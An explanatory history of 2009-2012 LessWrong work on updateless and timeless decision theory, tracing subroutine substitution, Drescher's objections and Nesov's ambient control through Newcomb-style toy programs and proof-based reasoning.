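# From subroutine substitution to ambient control and proof-based updateless decision theory, 2009 to 2012

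## The problem: a program choosing inside another program

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. In most versions, the agent lists the available actions, works out what would happen if it took each one, and takes the one with the best result. But "what would happen if" is hard to interpret when the agent is a deterministic computer program, because its code already determines the one action it will take.

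Between 2009 and 2012, a few people on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, and on an associated mailing list developed a series of related answers to this problem. Wei Dai began the series in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) by asking what follows from a program returning one output instead of another. His proposal became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. Early work evaluated an action by subroutine substitution, which replaces the agent's output with that action wherever the world calls the agent. Vladimir Nesov moved to "ambient control", in which the agent has influence through anything that follows from a statement about its decision. By August 2010 there was a design for an agent that searches for proofs about its own actions. Most of this work uses the same toy problem, which is now more than sixty years old.

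### Newcomb's problem as a program

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives a version in which a Predictor with a perfect record over a thousand games offers a player two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only B or take both. The Predictor put the million in B if it expected the player to take only B, and left B empty if it expected the player to take both. It has since moved on to its next game, so nothing the player does can change what B contains.

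Everyone who took only B has gone home with $1,000,000, and everyone who took both has gone home with $1,000, which looks like a good reason to take only B. But the contents are already fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever B holds: $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 if B is full, and $1,000 against nothing if it is empty. Decision theorists disagree about which choice is right. Evidential decision theory recommends the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken, which is taking only B. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best physical effects, which is taking both. According to Benford, who wrote papers with Newcomb and recalls their conversations in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Newcomb himself would take only B because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

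In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a LessWrong post of August 2010, the user cousin_it boiled the story down to a few lines of code. Lightly rewritten, they are:

```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0         # the prediction
    return box_b + (box_a if agent() == 2 else 0)  # the act
```

Here `agent()` is a function that takes no input and returns 1 to take only B or 2 to take both. A *world program*, such as `world()`, contains the agent and returns the utility of the outcome. `world()` calls the agent twice, once to fill the box and once to open it. It returns 1,000,000 if `agent()` returns 1, and 1,000 if `agent()` returns 2. The other two sums in the causal argument, $1,001,000 and $0, are impossible here because they would require a deterministic function with no input to return different answers on the two calls.

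Yudkowsky describes a physical setup that justifies writing the prediction as a call to the agent itself. Andy is a mind running on a computer. At seven in the morning the experimenters copy Andy, run the copy through an exact duplicate of the experiment, and fill box B according to what the copy does. Andy chooses at eight. The box is full or empty before Andy decides, as the causal theorist insists, but the prediction can't be wrong, just as two working calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, can't disagree about 678 times 987. Anyone who has an ordinary program's code can predict its choice in the same way, by running it early.

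### What "if agent() returned 2" could mean

Suppose the code of `agent()` returns 1. To call that a good choice, we need to compare the million with what would have happened had it returned 2. But the function could not have returned 2 without being a different function, whereas a coin that landed heads could have landed tails. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare supposing that the function returned 2 to imagining that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336, since neither is true in any possible world.

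Probability does not obviously help. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take, and probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined. Adding a little noise gives every action some chance of happening, but the agent then judges a rare action together with the unusual events that cause it. In their example, an agent will almost certainly take a poor action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on the best action, the agent has been damaged and would give up a good deal to be reset, so the best action looks worse than it is.

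Yudkowsky and Soares try replacing the question "what if this program had a different output?" with "what if I ran a different program?" and find that the original difficulty remains. The Predictor has modelled the program that the agent actually runs. For the prediction to match the act, the agent must imagine a world where the Predictor acts as though that program behaved like the replacement, which again means supposing that a fixed program does something it does not do.

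They regard the gap as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if some conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. That is fair, but those mathematicians have not settled the question, whereas in cousin_it's set-up `agent()` can read the complete source code of both itself and `world()`. It cannot find its output by running itself, however, because the inner run would start another run, and so on without end. So it can be ignorant of its output even with perfect access to the code. The remaining problem is to specify what an agent in that position may suppose, and what follows from the supposition.

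### Changing the act or changing the computation

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been otherwise. Causal decision theory builds its counterfactuals by intervening on a physical event at the moment of choice. In the formalism of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, one cuts the action off from its causes, sets it to the value under consideration, and traces the effects forward. Everything that is not causally downstream stays as it was. Soares and Fallenstein call the result a physical counterfactual. In the world program above, this means changing the call on the last line but not the earlier one, so `box_b` keeps its value and 2 yields a thousand more than 1.

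In a logical counterfactual, we suppose instead that the computation has a different output everywhere it runs. Both calls then change together, and outputting 1 yields 999,000 more than outputting 2.

The difference is starker with no Predictor in the story at all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

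| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players are two identical deterministic programs, each of which knows that the other is identical. Neither player's move causes the other's, so the physical counterfactual varies one player's move while holding the other's fixed. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so both programs defect and each gets 1. Under the logical counterfactual, the program compares both cooperating, worth 2, with both defecting, worth 1, and cooperates. The causal calculation is wrong because it gives weight to the two outcomes where the players' moves differ, which identical programs cannot reach.

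Many decision theorists accept the causal verdict anyway. On their view, a player's choice doesn't affect the other player's move, and defecting does better against either move. In Newcomb's problem, they say, the Predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, much as a rich eccentric might pay people to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a game is unfair when it pays agents for *how* they decide, for example by singling out those that follow the rule "take the alphabetically first action". Newcomb's Predictor considers only which boxes the player takes, and any agent can take one box. The world program supports their reply in this example, since `world()` uses only the number that `agent()` returns.

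Causal decision theory can also recommend different actions before and after an agent is copied. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that is about to be copied and then matched against its copy. Before the copying, causal decision theory recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because the rewrite will cause both players to cooperate and receive 2 instead of 1. If the agent doesn't rewrite itself in time, the theory recommends defecting after the copying, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed.

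All this favours the logical reading but leaves open how to compute it. The computation has to determine which things in the world change along with the agent's output and which stay the same. Two calculators working on the same sum must show the same answer, but if both are pink, that is a coincidence, and repainting one would not affect the other. Exact copies of the agent are the easy case. It is harder when an opponent runs the agent's algorithm in another programming language or in scrambled code, or does whatever the agent does four times out of five. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory general rule for telling what changes and what doesn't. The proof-searching agents handle this by deduction, treating whatever provably follows from "`agent()` returns 2" as what would happen if the agent returned 2.

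### When "if" is true for the wrong reason

Logic has a standard meaning for "if A then B", the *material conditional*, which is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. A conditional whose first part (its antecedent) is false is therefore true whether the second part is true or false. If `agent()` returns 1, then "if `agent()` returns 2, `world()` returns 1,000" is true, and it would still be true with 5 or a trillion in place of 1,000.

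A commenter on cousin_it's post showed how badly this can mislead an agent. Suppose a world returns 1,000 if `agent()` returns 1, and 5 otherwise. The agent is given two statements as advice: returning 1 implies a payoff of 1, and returning 2 implies a payoff of 5. It returns 2 and collects 5, which is 995 less than it could have received. Both statements are true, the first because its antecedent is false and the second because it describes what happened. In reply, cousin_it suggested that the distinction between true and provable statements might be central to decision theory.

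Requiring a proof rules out some claims about what an action would yield. From the text of that little world, without knowing how `agent()` works inside, one can prove that returning 1 yields 1,000 and cannot prove that it yields 1. But this protection is incomplete, because in ordinary logic a contradiction proves everything, a fact known as the *principle of explosion*. Suppose both A and not-A are given. A implies "A or B", and not-A rules out A, so B follows, whatever B is. So once a formal system has proved that `agent()` does not return 2, it can also prove that returning 2 leads to any payoff at all.

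### Proofs about programs

The formal system in most of this work is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It consists of rules of inference and axioms about the natural numbers, covering addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof is a finite list of lines, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, and a computer can check it. PA's sentences are only about numbers, but *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) presents a demonstration that PA can represent every computable function. The statement "`agent()` returns 1" can therefore be translated into arithmetic, and if the program does halt with output 1, PA can prove it. Sentences and proofs can also be coded as numbers, so PA can express "PA proves P".

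An agent that is to prove things about itself needs its own source code, and at first sight no program could hold its complete text, since the text would have to be longer than itself. *Quining* gets round this. The program stores a template of itself with a gap in it, and fills the gap with the template. Two lines of Python are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

When run, they print exactly their own text. A longer program can build its own text the same way and pass it to a proof search instead of printing it.

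The same device lets sentences of arithmetic refer to their own provability. Martin Löb used it in 1955 to prove what is now called *Löb's theorem*: if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P. In other words, PA can prove that a PA proof of P would guarantee P only if it can already prove P.

The twelve-line proof in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* starts from a sentence S equivalent to "if PA proves S, then P". Suppose PA proves S. Then PA proves "if PA proves S, then P". It also proves that it proves S, so it proves P. By the theorem's assumption, P then holds. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if PA proves S, then P", which is equivalent to S. PA therefore proves S, and so it proves P.

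*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, a set of lecture notes on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes the theorem's importance in that work to algorithms that treat their own output as part of the world they reason about. If an agent's code makes it take an action when it finds a proof that it will, then the statement "if there is a proof that I will take this action, I will take it" is true of that code. If Peano arithmetic can prove this statement, then by Löb's theorem it can also prove that the agent will take the action.

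A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, since contradictions are not true, but a consistent system can be unsound. "PA is consistent" amounts to "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem, if PA could prove its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA, if consistent, cannot prove that it is, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore gives a consistent system, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, and there is none. The enlarged system is unsound, though, because it proves falsehoods, such as that a program checking every PA proof in turn for a contradiction will eventually find one and stop, when in fact the program runs for ever. A consistent extension of PA is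 never wrong about the output of a program that halts, because PA can verify the finished run step by step. For claims about searches that may never end, an agent needs a sound system.

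## 2009 to early 2010: replacing the output of a subroutine

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string of bits X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output string Y. Running S won't help it choose, because the problem is to work out what S should be. So Dai asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of another string Z.

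Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, and someone who knows that program's code can trace how this affects the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects the *computational consequences* of Y. His *logical consequences* also include effects on programs that never call S. Such a program might call a separate subroutine S′ that gives the same output as S on every input, so choosing the output of S also fixes what the program receives. S′ can also be less closely related to S. It might return only the first bit of S's output, or match S on only some inputs.

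People mostly care about physical effects, so Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, with S running inside it. An agent that cares about the universe then cares about how this world program runs.

### Dai's algorithm

S contains a list of the world programs it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U. An execution history E1 is a complete record of one way P1 might run, E2 does the same for P2, and U assigns a number to each list of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. When S receives X, it considers every possible output Y. For each one it forms a probability distribution P_Y over the lists of histories, which expresses how likely each list is if S returns Y. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility:

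Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)

S assigns probabilities to the runs of deterministic programs because it cannot work out everything that follows from its own code and the code of the world programs. A "mathematical intuition" subroutine, usually called the mathematical intuition module, estimates what follows, but Dai does not specify how it works. How to reason under this kind of uncertainty was an open problem, and Dai describes expected utility as a placeholder until someone solves it. A second open problem was how to translate a person's wishes about the physical world into preferences about programs.

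The preferences represent ordinary uncertainty about which universe we live in. If what you want from one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, U splits into a weight for each program and a separate utility function for each program's history. The weights then serve as prior probabilities. Dai suggests that the default list should include every mathematical structure, since we can't rule out Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all of them physically exist. The theory came from that hypothesis. Dai told Yudkowsky in the comments that if all mathematical structures exist, it is hard to see what consequences a choice could have except logical ones.

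### Substitution as a procedure

The module has an easy job when the world program's calls to S are in plain view. The agent can then use subroutine substitution:

1. Mark every place where the world program calls S with the input X.
2. Put a constant Y in place of each marked call.
3. Run the resulting program and note the utility it returns.
4. Do the same for every other possible output, and return the one with the highest utility.

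In the Newcomb program of the previous section, the calls are to `agent()`, which takes no input. Replacing both of them with a constant `y` gives:

```
def world_if(y):
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if y == 1 else 0
    return box_b + (box_a if y == 2 else 0)
```

`world_if(1)` returns 1,000,000 and `world_if(2)` returns 1,000, so the agent takes only box B. The procedure avoids the problem of false antecedents because `world_if(2)` is an ordinary program, and computing its result doesn't require deciding what follows from a false statement about `agent()`.

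Substitution changes only the calls that someone has marked. A commenter on Dai's post proposed building these marks into the rules of the game. In this version, the world program calls an opaque "oracle" that always returns the player's future output, and the player tries out each choice in place of those calls. The player never simulates the oracle, so there is no infinite regress. The commenter argued that without the marks, no general method could find the relevant calls. This follows from Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property.

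Dai thought an AI would have to judge other programs with fallible methods anyway, and that this was a reason to have a theory of mathematical uncertainty. He also doubted that the labels solved much. If turning a situation into a labelled program is hard, whoever does it may have solved most of the problem before the AI begins. An AI that met a predictor in real life would have to work out for itself where the labels go.

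### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's main example is a problem that Nesov had devised. Omega, a trustworthy superintelligence, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money. Dai's world program, lightly rewritten, starts the agent off with $100:

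```
def mugging(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "give":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and omega_predict(S, "heads") == "give":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

If the prediction is accurate, an agent that gives up its $100 ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way. Dai's algorithm therefore gives up the $100. A more conventional agent would first update on its observation, setting the probability of heads to 1. It would then compare ending with nothing to ending with $100, and refuse.

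Dai's algorithm has no such step. The input "heads" determines which calls the agent is answering, but the run in which the coin lands tails keeps its weight of one half. This is the "updateless" part of updateless decision theory. Dai credited Nesov with both the problem and this solution, and claimed only to have made the solution easier to follow. Nesov saw little new in it, describing it as ordinary expected utility applied to the choice of a whole strategy. Dai's 2009 algorithm, however, chose one output at a time. UDT 1.1 replaced this with a choice of whole policies in February 2010.

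An agent that never updates can still learn from evidence. In Dai's second example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the world program draws them one by one. Before each draw, it calls S with the colours drawn so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. The program then adds to the score the logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour drawn. S chooses the answers with the best average score over all possible orders. S never receives a given history in orders that don't produce it, so those orders don't affect its best answer to that history. As in Bayesian updating, the best answer is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red and 3/8 after two.

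In the mugging program, the result of substitution depends on how `omega_predict` works. If that function runs S on the input "heads", it contains another call to S that can be marked for substitution, and substitution yields the figures above. If it instead analyzes the code of S and returns a prediction without calling S, substitution leaves the prediction the same whether S gives or refuses. Giving then costs $100 on heads and gains nothing on tails, so it is $50 worse on average and the agent refuses.

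Here the mathematical intuition module must analyse `omega_predict` and estimate how its verdict varies with the output of S. Let *g* be the probability of the verdict "give" if S gives, and *r* its probability if S refuses. Giving is worth 50 + 5,000*g* and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000*r*, so S should give whenever *g* exceeds *r* by more than one percentage point. Even a poor predictor is good enough, provided the module detects that the two outputs are connected.

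### Yudkowsky's causal graph

Dai wrote the post partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own theory soon, though he had been hinting at it. Yudkowsky had been saving the theory for a possible PhD thesis, and in the comments he congratulated Dai on finding its key insight. This surprised Dai, who had expected to have to defend the post. Later that month, Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) outlined the theory. An agent running timeless decision theory (TDT) chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, and so also the output of every copy and simulation of that computation.

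Yudkowsky built this on Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Under Pearl's rules, if you know all the causes of two events and have seen none of their joint effects, learning about one event should not change what you believe about the other. Yudkowsky's counterexample has one calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. You know exactly how each calculator starts out but haven't done the multiplication. When you learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you conclude that the one on Venus does too. A graph of purely physical events can't account for this inference, so Yudkowsky added a node for the result of the abstract computation, with an arrow to each display. If two of three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088 and the third showed 56,086, you would treat the displays as evidence about this node, as you would treat symptoms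 as evidence about a disease.

The agent's own decision computation gets a node of the same kind. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from it to the prediction and another to the act. TDT intervenes on the node, so the prediction and the act change together. The agent takes the action A that maximises the following sum over outcomes O:

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

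The symbol □→ means "would lead to", and the agent evaluates it by setting the node to A and following the arrows. "This computation" refers to the computation that contains the formula, using the kind of self-reference found in quining.

Setting the node has much the same effect as replacing every call to S, but the two theories treat observations differently. TDT uses probabilities already updated on what the agent has seen. Yudkowsky said this put counterfactual mugging outside the class of problems TDT covered, because the probability of heads is no longer one half once the agent has seen the coin. He thought Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems.

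They also disagreed about whether the graph was necessary. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) began as a reply to Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*. Drescher had proposed an agent that takes whichever action implies, by the agent's own system of inference, the set of facts it most prefers. But he also described a problem for such agents. Suppose action A6 is worth 6, action A7 is worth 7, and the agent knows that it always maximises utility. If it supposes that it takes A6, it can infer that A6 is worth at least 7, because a maximiser would not pass up 7.

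Dai replied that S would instead evaluate A6 by running the world program with "return A6" in place of S, which gives 6. He acknowledged that this answer assumes the mathematical intuition module works by substitution. Yudkowsky granted that an agent able to run all of reality outside itself as a program might not need a causal graph. But a real computer is part of the physical world. Its transistors exert a tiny gravitational pull on everything else, and the agent can't know what state they will be in until it has finished computing.

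Yudkowsky took the trap to show that an agent should not treat a supposed output like an observed one. In a comment on *What Program Are You*, a LessWrong post of October 2009, he wrote that if you saw a copy of your own decision process choose A2, you could infer that A2 had the higher expected utility, and also infer the facts about the world that would make this true. You should not infer any of this from merely supposing that you choose A2. He made the same distinction with the Kennedy assassination. If we learned that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, we would conclude that somebody else did, but if Oswald hadn't shot him, probably nobody would have. The causal graph was meant to distinguish these two kinds of "if".

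### Drescher's digit of pi

The outline of TDT has the agent set its own computation and "all instantiations of other computations dependent on that logical computation". Drescher asked what "dependent" meant, and Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing various outputs for C lets us infer something new about the output of D, given that we don't know everything that follows from what we know. Drescher replied with a counterexample, which he posted in February 2010 as *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*.

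The example modifies a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In the original, the predictor simulates what the player would do on seeing a million dollars in the large box, and puts the million there if the simulated player takes only that box. Drescher's predictor uses two modules. Module D is the simulation, and its output is true if the player would take only the large box. Module E computes whether the *i*th digit of pi is zero, for an *i* so large that the player can do no better than assign this a probability of 0.1. The predictor puts the million in the large box if exactly one of D and E is true.

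The player sees the million, so the player knows that exactly one of D and E is true. If the player takes both boxes, D is false, so E is true and the digit is zero. If the player takes only the large box, D is true, so E is false and the digit is not zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit of pi therefore depends on the player's choice. A player who cares enough about the digit being zero would take both boxes to make it zero, even though nobody can choose a digit of pi.

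Drescher imagined many trials, each with a different player and a different *i*. The digit is zero in about a tenth of the trials, whether the players take one box or two. But players who would take only the large box find the million in nine trials out of ten, compared with one in ten for players who would take both. A commenter pointed out that the digit is zero for every player who sees the million and takes both boxes, and asked why one shouldn't choose to be among them. Drescher answered that if the player took both boxes, the large box would probably have been empty, even though the player can see that it is full.

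Dai worked through the example with a world program that pays an extra billion dollars if the digit is zero. A player who finds the large box empty takes both boxes. The choice on seeing the million then leads to these payoffs:

| On seeing the million | Digit is zero (0.1) | Digit is not zero (0.9) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take only the large box** | $1,000,001,000 (box empty) | $1,000,000 (box full) | $100,900,100 |
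| **Take both** | $1,001,001,000 (box full) | $1,000 (box empty) | $100,101,000 |

The billion is paid in a tenth of cases in both rows, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and taking only the large box is worth $799,100 more. Dai's agent gets this right because it sets its observation aside when working out what depends on its output. Because it doesn't take the full box as given, it can't infer the digit from its choice.

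TDT does take the full box as given, so Yudkowsky needed another solution. He considered building a graph of which mathematical facts make other mathematical facts true, but preferred to treat mathematical knowledge differently when it comes from observation. The player knows only from looking at a box that exactly one of D and E is true. The graph should therefore have arrows from D and E to the state of the box, so that changing D would change the box but not E.

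Yudkowsky admitted that the rule looked ad hoc but thought it helped with another case. Suppose Omega tells you that you and Agent X make the same move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Agent X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Omega may have learned of the match only by checking both moves, and then your cooperating would not change what is written on the paper. If you had instead examined two programs and seen, before knowing their output, that they must return the same one, you could treat one program's output as depending on the other's.

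Drescher doubted that anyone could draw the line between mathematical reasoning and observation. If an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true, we learn a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. The predictor could also tell the player, as a theorem about the program that runs the universe, that the box contains a million, and the player could rely on this without looking. Drescher also asked why the causal graph would be needed if Yudkowsky found a general way to evaluate mathematical counterfactuals, since the agent could simply ask what taking one box would entail. Dai replied that this was basically his own approach, and later wrote that he still didn't see why TDT needed the extra machinery.

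### Writing S in more than one place

Drescher had a complaint about Dai's approach too. The world program for Drescher's example uses the name S both inside the predictor and at the moment of choice, which in effect asserts that the two computations vary together. But whether they vary together is what a decision theory is supposed to determine. Drescher offered a second program in which the predictor examines a constant, S1, that may in fact be identical to S. The same change to the simpler Newcomb program gives:

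```
def world_1():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if S1() == 1 else 0
    return box_b + (box_a if S() == 2 else 0)
```

If S and S1 both return 1, this program and the original describe the same physical events and both return 1,000,000. They differ only when a value is substituted for S. Replacing S with 2 makes the original return 1,000, but makes the second program return 1,001,000, because S1 still returns 1. An agent using the second program would therefore take both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would. Drescher agreed that Dai's program was the right one, but wanted to know what made it right.

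Dai replied that S is a fixed piece of code, not a variable. A real AI would care about all possible world programs, and would find out which ones it was in by checking which call it with its current inputs. In thought experiments, we assume that Omega has already given the agent good reason to trust its description of the set-up. Another commenter argued that the world program is part of the problem description, not the analysis. If two translations of a story give different payoffs for some output of S, the story is underspecified. Drescher's second program describes an Omega that simulates somebody else.

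Drescher replied that the story specifies all the physical facts, and that these are the same in both programs. The programs differ only in what would happen if the agent did something it does not do, and working that out is the main job of a decision theory.

Drescher has the stronger argument about substitution. Both programs call S with the same inputs, so Dai's check can't distinguish them. A puzzle-setter can specify the program, but an AI facing a real predictor has to write its own. Dai had made the same objection to the labelled oracle six months earlier. Dai's full algorithm could still give the right answer with either program if its mathematical intuition module recognised that S1 computes the same thing as S.

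## 2010: Nesov's ambient control and why substitution was given up

In May 2010 Dai and Nesov argued about whether an agent running updateless decision theory could recognise copies of itself that nobody had marked as copies. AlephNeil, a newcomer to LessWrong, had posted an introduction to the theory that drew decision problems as trees. Each branch point was a choice by the player, a chance event, or a response by a predictor such as Omega to the player's strategy. AlephNeil treated each of the predictor's branch points as another point where the player chooses, with the same information as before. The player then picks the strategy with the best average result over the whole tree. This is subroutine substitution drawn as a diagram, and it works only if someone has already linked the predictor's branch points to the player's.

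Nesov objected that the theory relies on the problem statement to list the agent's locations, so an agent following it would overlook another program with identical source code unless the problem statement pointed that program out. AlephNeil asked whether the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if Omega examined a program T with the same source code as S but a different name, and whether the mathematical intuition module couldn't at least notice that two programs have the same code.

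Nesov thought not, because on his reading the world program has a parameter in place of the agent's code, and the agent has to work out what that code should be. An agent that treats its own code as an unknown has nothing to compare T with, so someone would have to decide by hand, before applying the theory, whether T counts as the agent.

Dai replied that S stands for the agent's source code, which the agent knows through quining, and is not a special symbol for "a copy of the agent". He had never intended anyone to supply the agent's locations. The agent was supposed to take account of copies, predictions and anything else logically related to it without explicitly searching for them. Dai admitted that the way it did this apparently had problems he did not know how to solve. Nesov then withdrew the objection, because he had mistaken the toy examples for the whole theory. AlephNeil had been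 right that the module's job included finding the points from which the agent affects the world. Nesov now called UDT "secretly ambient control", a term he explained in full four months later.

Dai's original post mostly supports his account that substitution was never the theory. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives the agent access to its own source code from the start, and its "logical consequences" include effects on programs that never call S. But S appears explicitly in Dai's worked examples, and his answer to Drescher's problem about the actions A6 and A7 relied on substitution. Dai's intention seems clear enough, but nobody had specified the mathematical intuition module, so in practice substitution was the only part of the procedure anyone could carry out.

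A later formal statement leaves substitution out. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, has the agent consider every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, and compute its expected utility by summing over execution histories E:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the mapping with the highest total and applies it to whatever input it receives. M(*f*, E) is the weight that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to the history E if the agent implements *f*. M contains all of the world's dependence on the agent, and the formula doesn't refer to any calls that someone could mark.

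Dai's reply also raised the question of how an agent knows that the code it obtains by quining is its own, and participants discussed this in the same thread. Suppose an agent contains a stored text S. It should answer "yes" if S is its source code, but "no" if somebody replaces S with S′ and changes nothing else. One participant concluded that this was impossible without an external device to read the agent's code back to it. People are worse off, since they have no stored text. Two people could have the same memories and experiences while one has a hidden flaw that makes him defect. The agents in this line of work don't solve this problem; their designers give them the right code.

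### Newcomb's problem with a differently written predictor

Nesov (2010) made the fullest case against substitution in *Controlling Constant Programs*, published that September. An ordinary control problem specifies some variables and how the outcome depends on them, and the solution is the setting of those variables that gives the best outcome. A *constant program* has no parameters, so its code alone determines its output. The Newcomb program `world()` and the program it calls, `agent()`, are both constant programs. Although the calls to `agent()` may look like a parameter, we could replace each one with the code of `agent()`, and then no single element of `world()` would be left to vary.

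To bring out the difficulty, Nesov changed the predictor. With the variable names used earlier, the new program is:

```
def world2():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0        # the prediction
    return box_b + (box_a if agent() == 2 else 0)  # the act
```

The agent knows that `agent2()` computes the same output as `agent()`, but the two programs need not resemble each other in any other way. Suppose the agent uses substitution and replaces only the marked call, `agent()`. It gets these results:

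| | Replace `agent()` with 1 | Replace `agent()` with 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **If `agent2()` returns 1** | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| **If `agent2()` returns 2** | 0 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes looks 1,000 better whatever the predictor `agent2()` returns, so the agent returns 2. But `agent2()` then also returns 2, and `world2()` returns 1,000. If the agent had been a program that returns 1, and the predictor had matched it, `world2()` would have returned 1,000,000. The agent would not find another copy of its own code by searching `world2()`, because the predictor's code is different.

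This has the form of Drescher's second program, with `agent2()` in the role of S1. Under Nesov's approach, it matters much less which program correctly translates the story, because an agent that can prove the two outputs match reaches the same decision from either program. If it can't prove this, there is something it doesn't know about the predictor, which it might learn by further reasoning.

The day after the post appeared, a commenter called Drahflow asked what was wrong with trying each action in place of the call to `agent()` and returning the best one. Nesov answered by pointing to `world2()`. Another commenter assumed that the world program would have to call the agent at least once. Nesov replied that it would not, because a third program, `agent3()`, could replace the remaining call. Substitution would then have nothing to replace and would give the same figure for both actions.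 An agent that could prove that `agent2()` and `agent3()` both match its own output would still take only box B.

Stating the dependence openly can make matters worse. In Nesov's next version, the world program receives the agent's action as a parameter:

```
def world3(action):
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    return box_b + (box_a if action == 2 else 0)
```

If `world3()` is treated as a function of `action`, taking both boxes looks better, since `world3(2)` is always 1,000 more than `world3(1)`. This is the causal decision theorist's argument written as code. But the agent's choice also determines which function `world3()` is, because the choice fixes the output of `agent2()`. Nesov used the term *explicit dependence bias* for the mistake of privileging the dependence in the problem statement over an equally important unstated one.

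As a remedy, Nesov proposed plugging in every parameter and treating the result as a constant program:

```
def world3_closed():
    return world3(agent())
```

Pasting in the code of `world3()` turns this into `world2()`. The agent now has no parameter to single out, and must work out from its own definition and the world's how the outcome depends on its decision.

### How an agent can control a constant

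If the code of `world2()` already determines its output, it is hard to see what the agent could control. Nesov's answer starts from the agent's ignorance. Even with the complete code, it usually can't infer whether "`agent()` returns 1" is true, but it can make that statement true by returning 1. So it can take the statement as a supposition and see what follows:

1. Suppose `agent()` returns 1.
2. `agent2()` has the same output as `agent()`, so it also returns 1.
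3. Box B therefore contains 1,000,000.
4. The agent leaves box A, so `world2()` returns 1,000,000.

The same steps starting from "`agent()` returns 2" lead to 1,000. The agent has now proved two conditionals, one for each action. Together they form what Nesov calls a *moral argument* for returning 1, a proved statement that justifies taking a particular action. The conditional for the action the agent actually takes has a true antecedent, so by returning 1 the agent also settles that `world2()` returns 1,000,000. The other conditional has a false antecedent and implies nothing about what `world2()` returns. The agent normally can't tell beforehand which antecedent is false, so it can't derive a contradiction from either one.

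A simpler example is a world program that calls the agent and returns 1 if the agent's answer is odd and 0 if it is even. The program has no parameters and only one possible output. An agent that has read the program but doesn't yet know its own answer can prove that an odd answer gives 1, and so return an odd number.

Step 2 of the argument still replaces one expression with another, as substitution does. The agent can make the replacement because it knows that the two programs have the same output, whereas substitution relies on someone having marked what to replace. When a world program explicitly calls `agent()` at every relevant place, the two methods give the same figures, which is probably why the toy examples did little to distinguish them.

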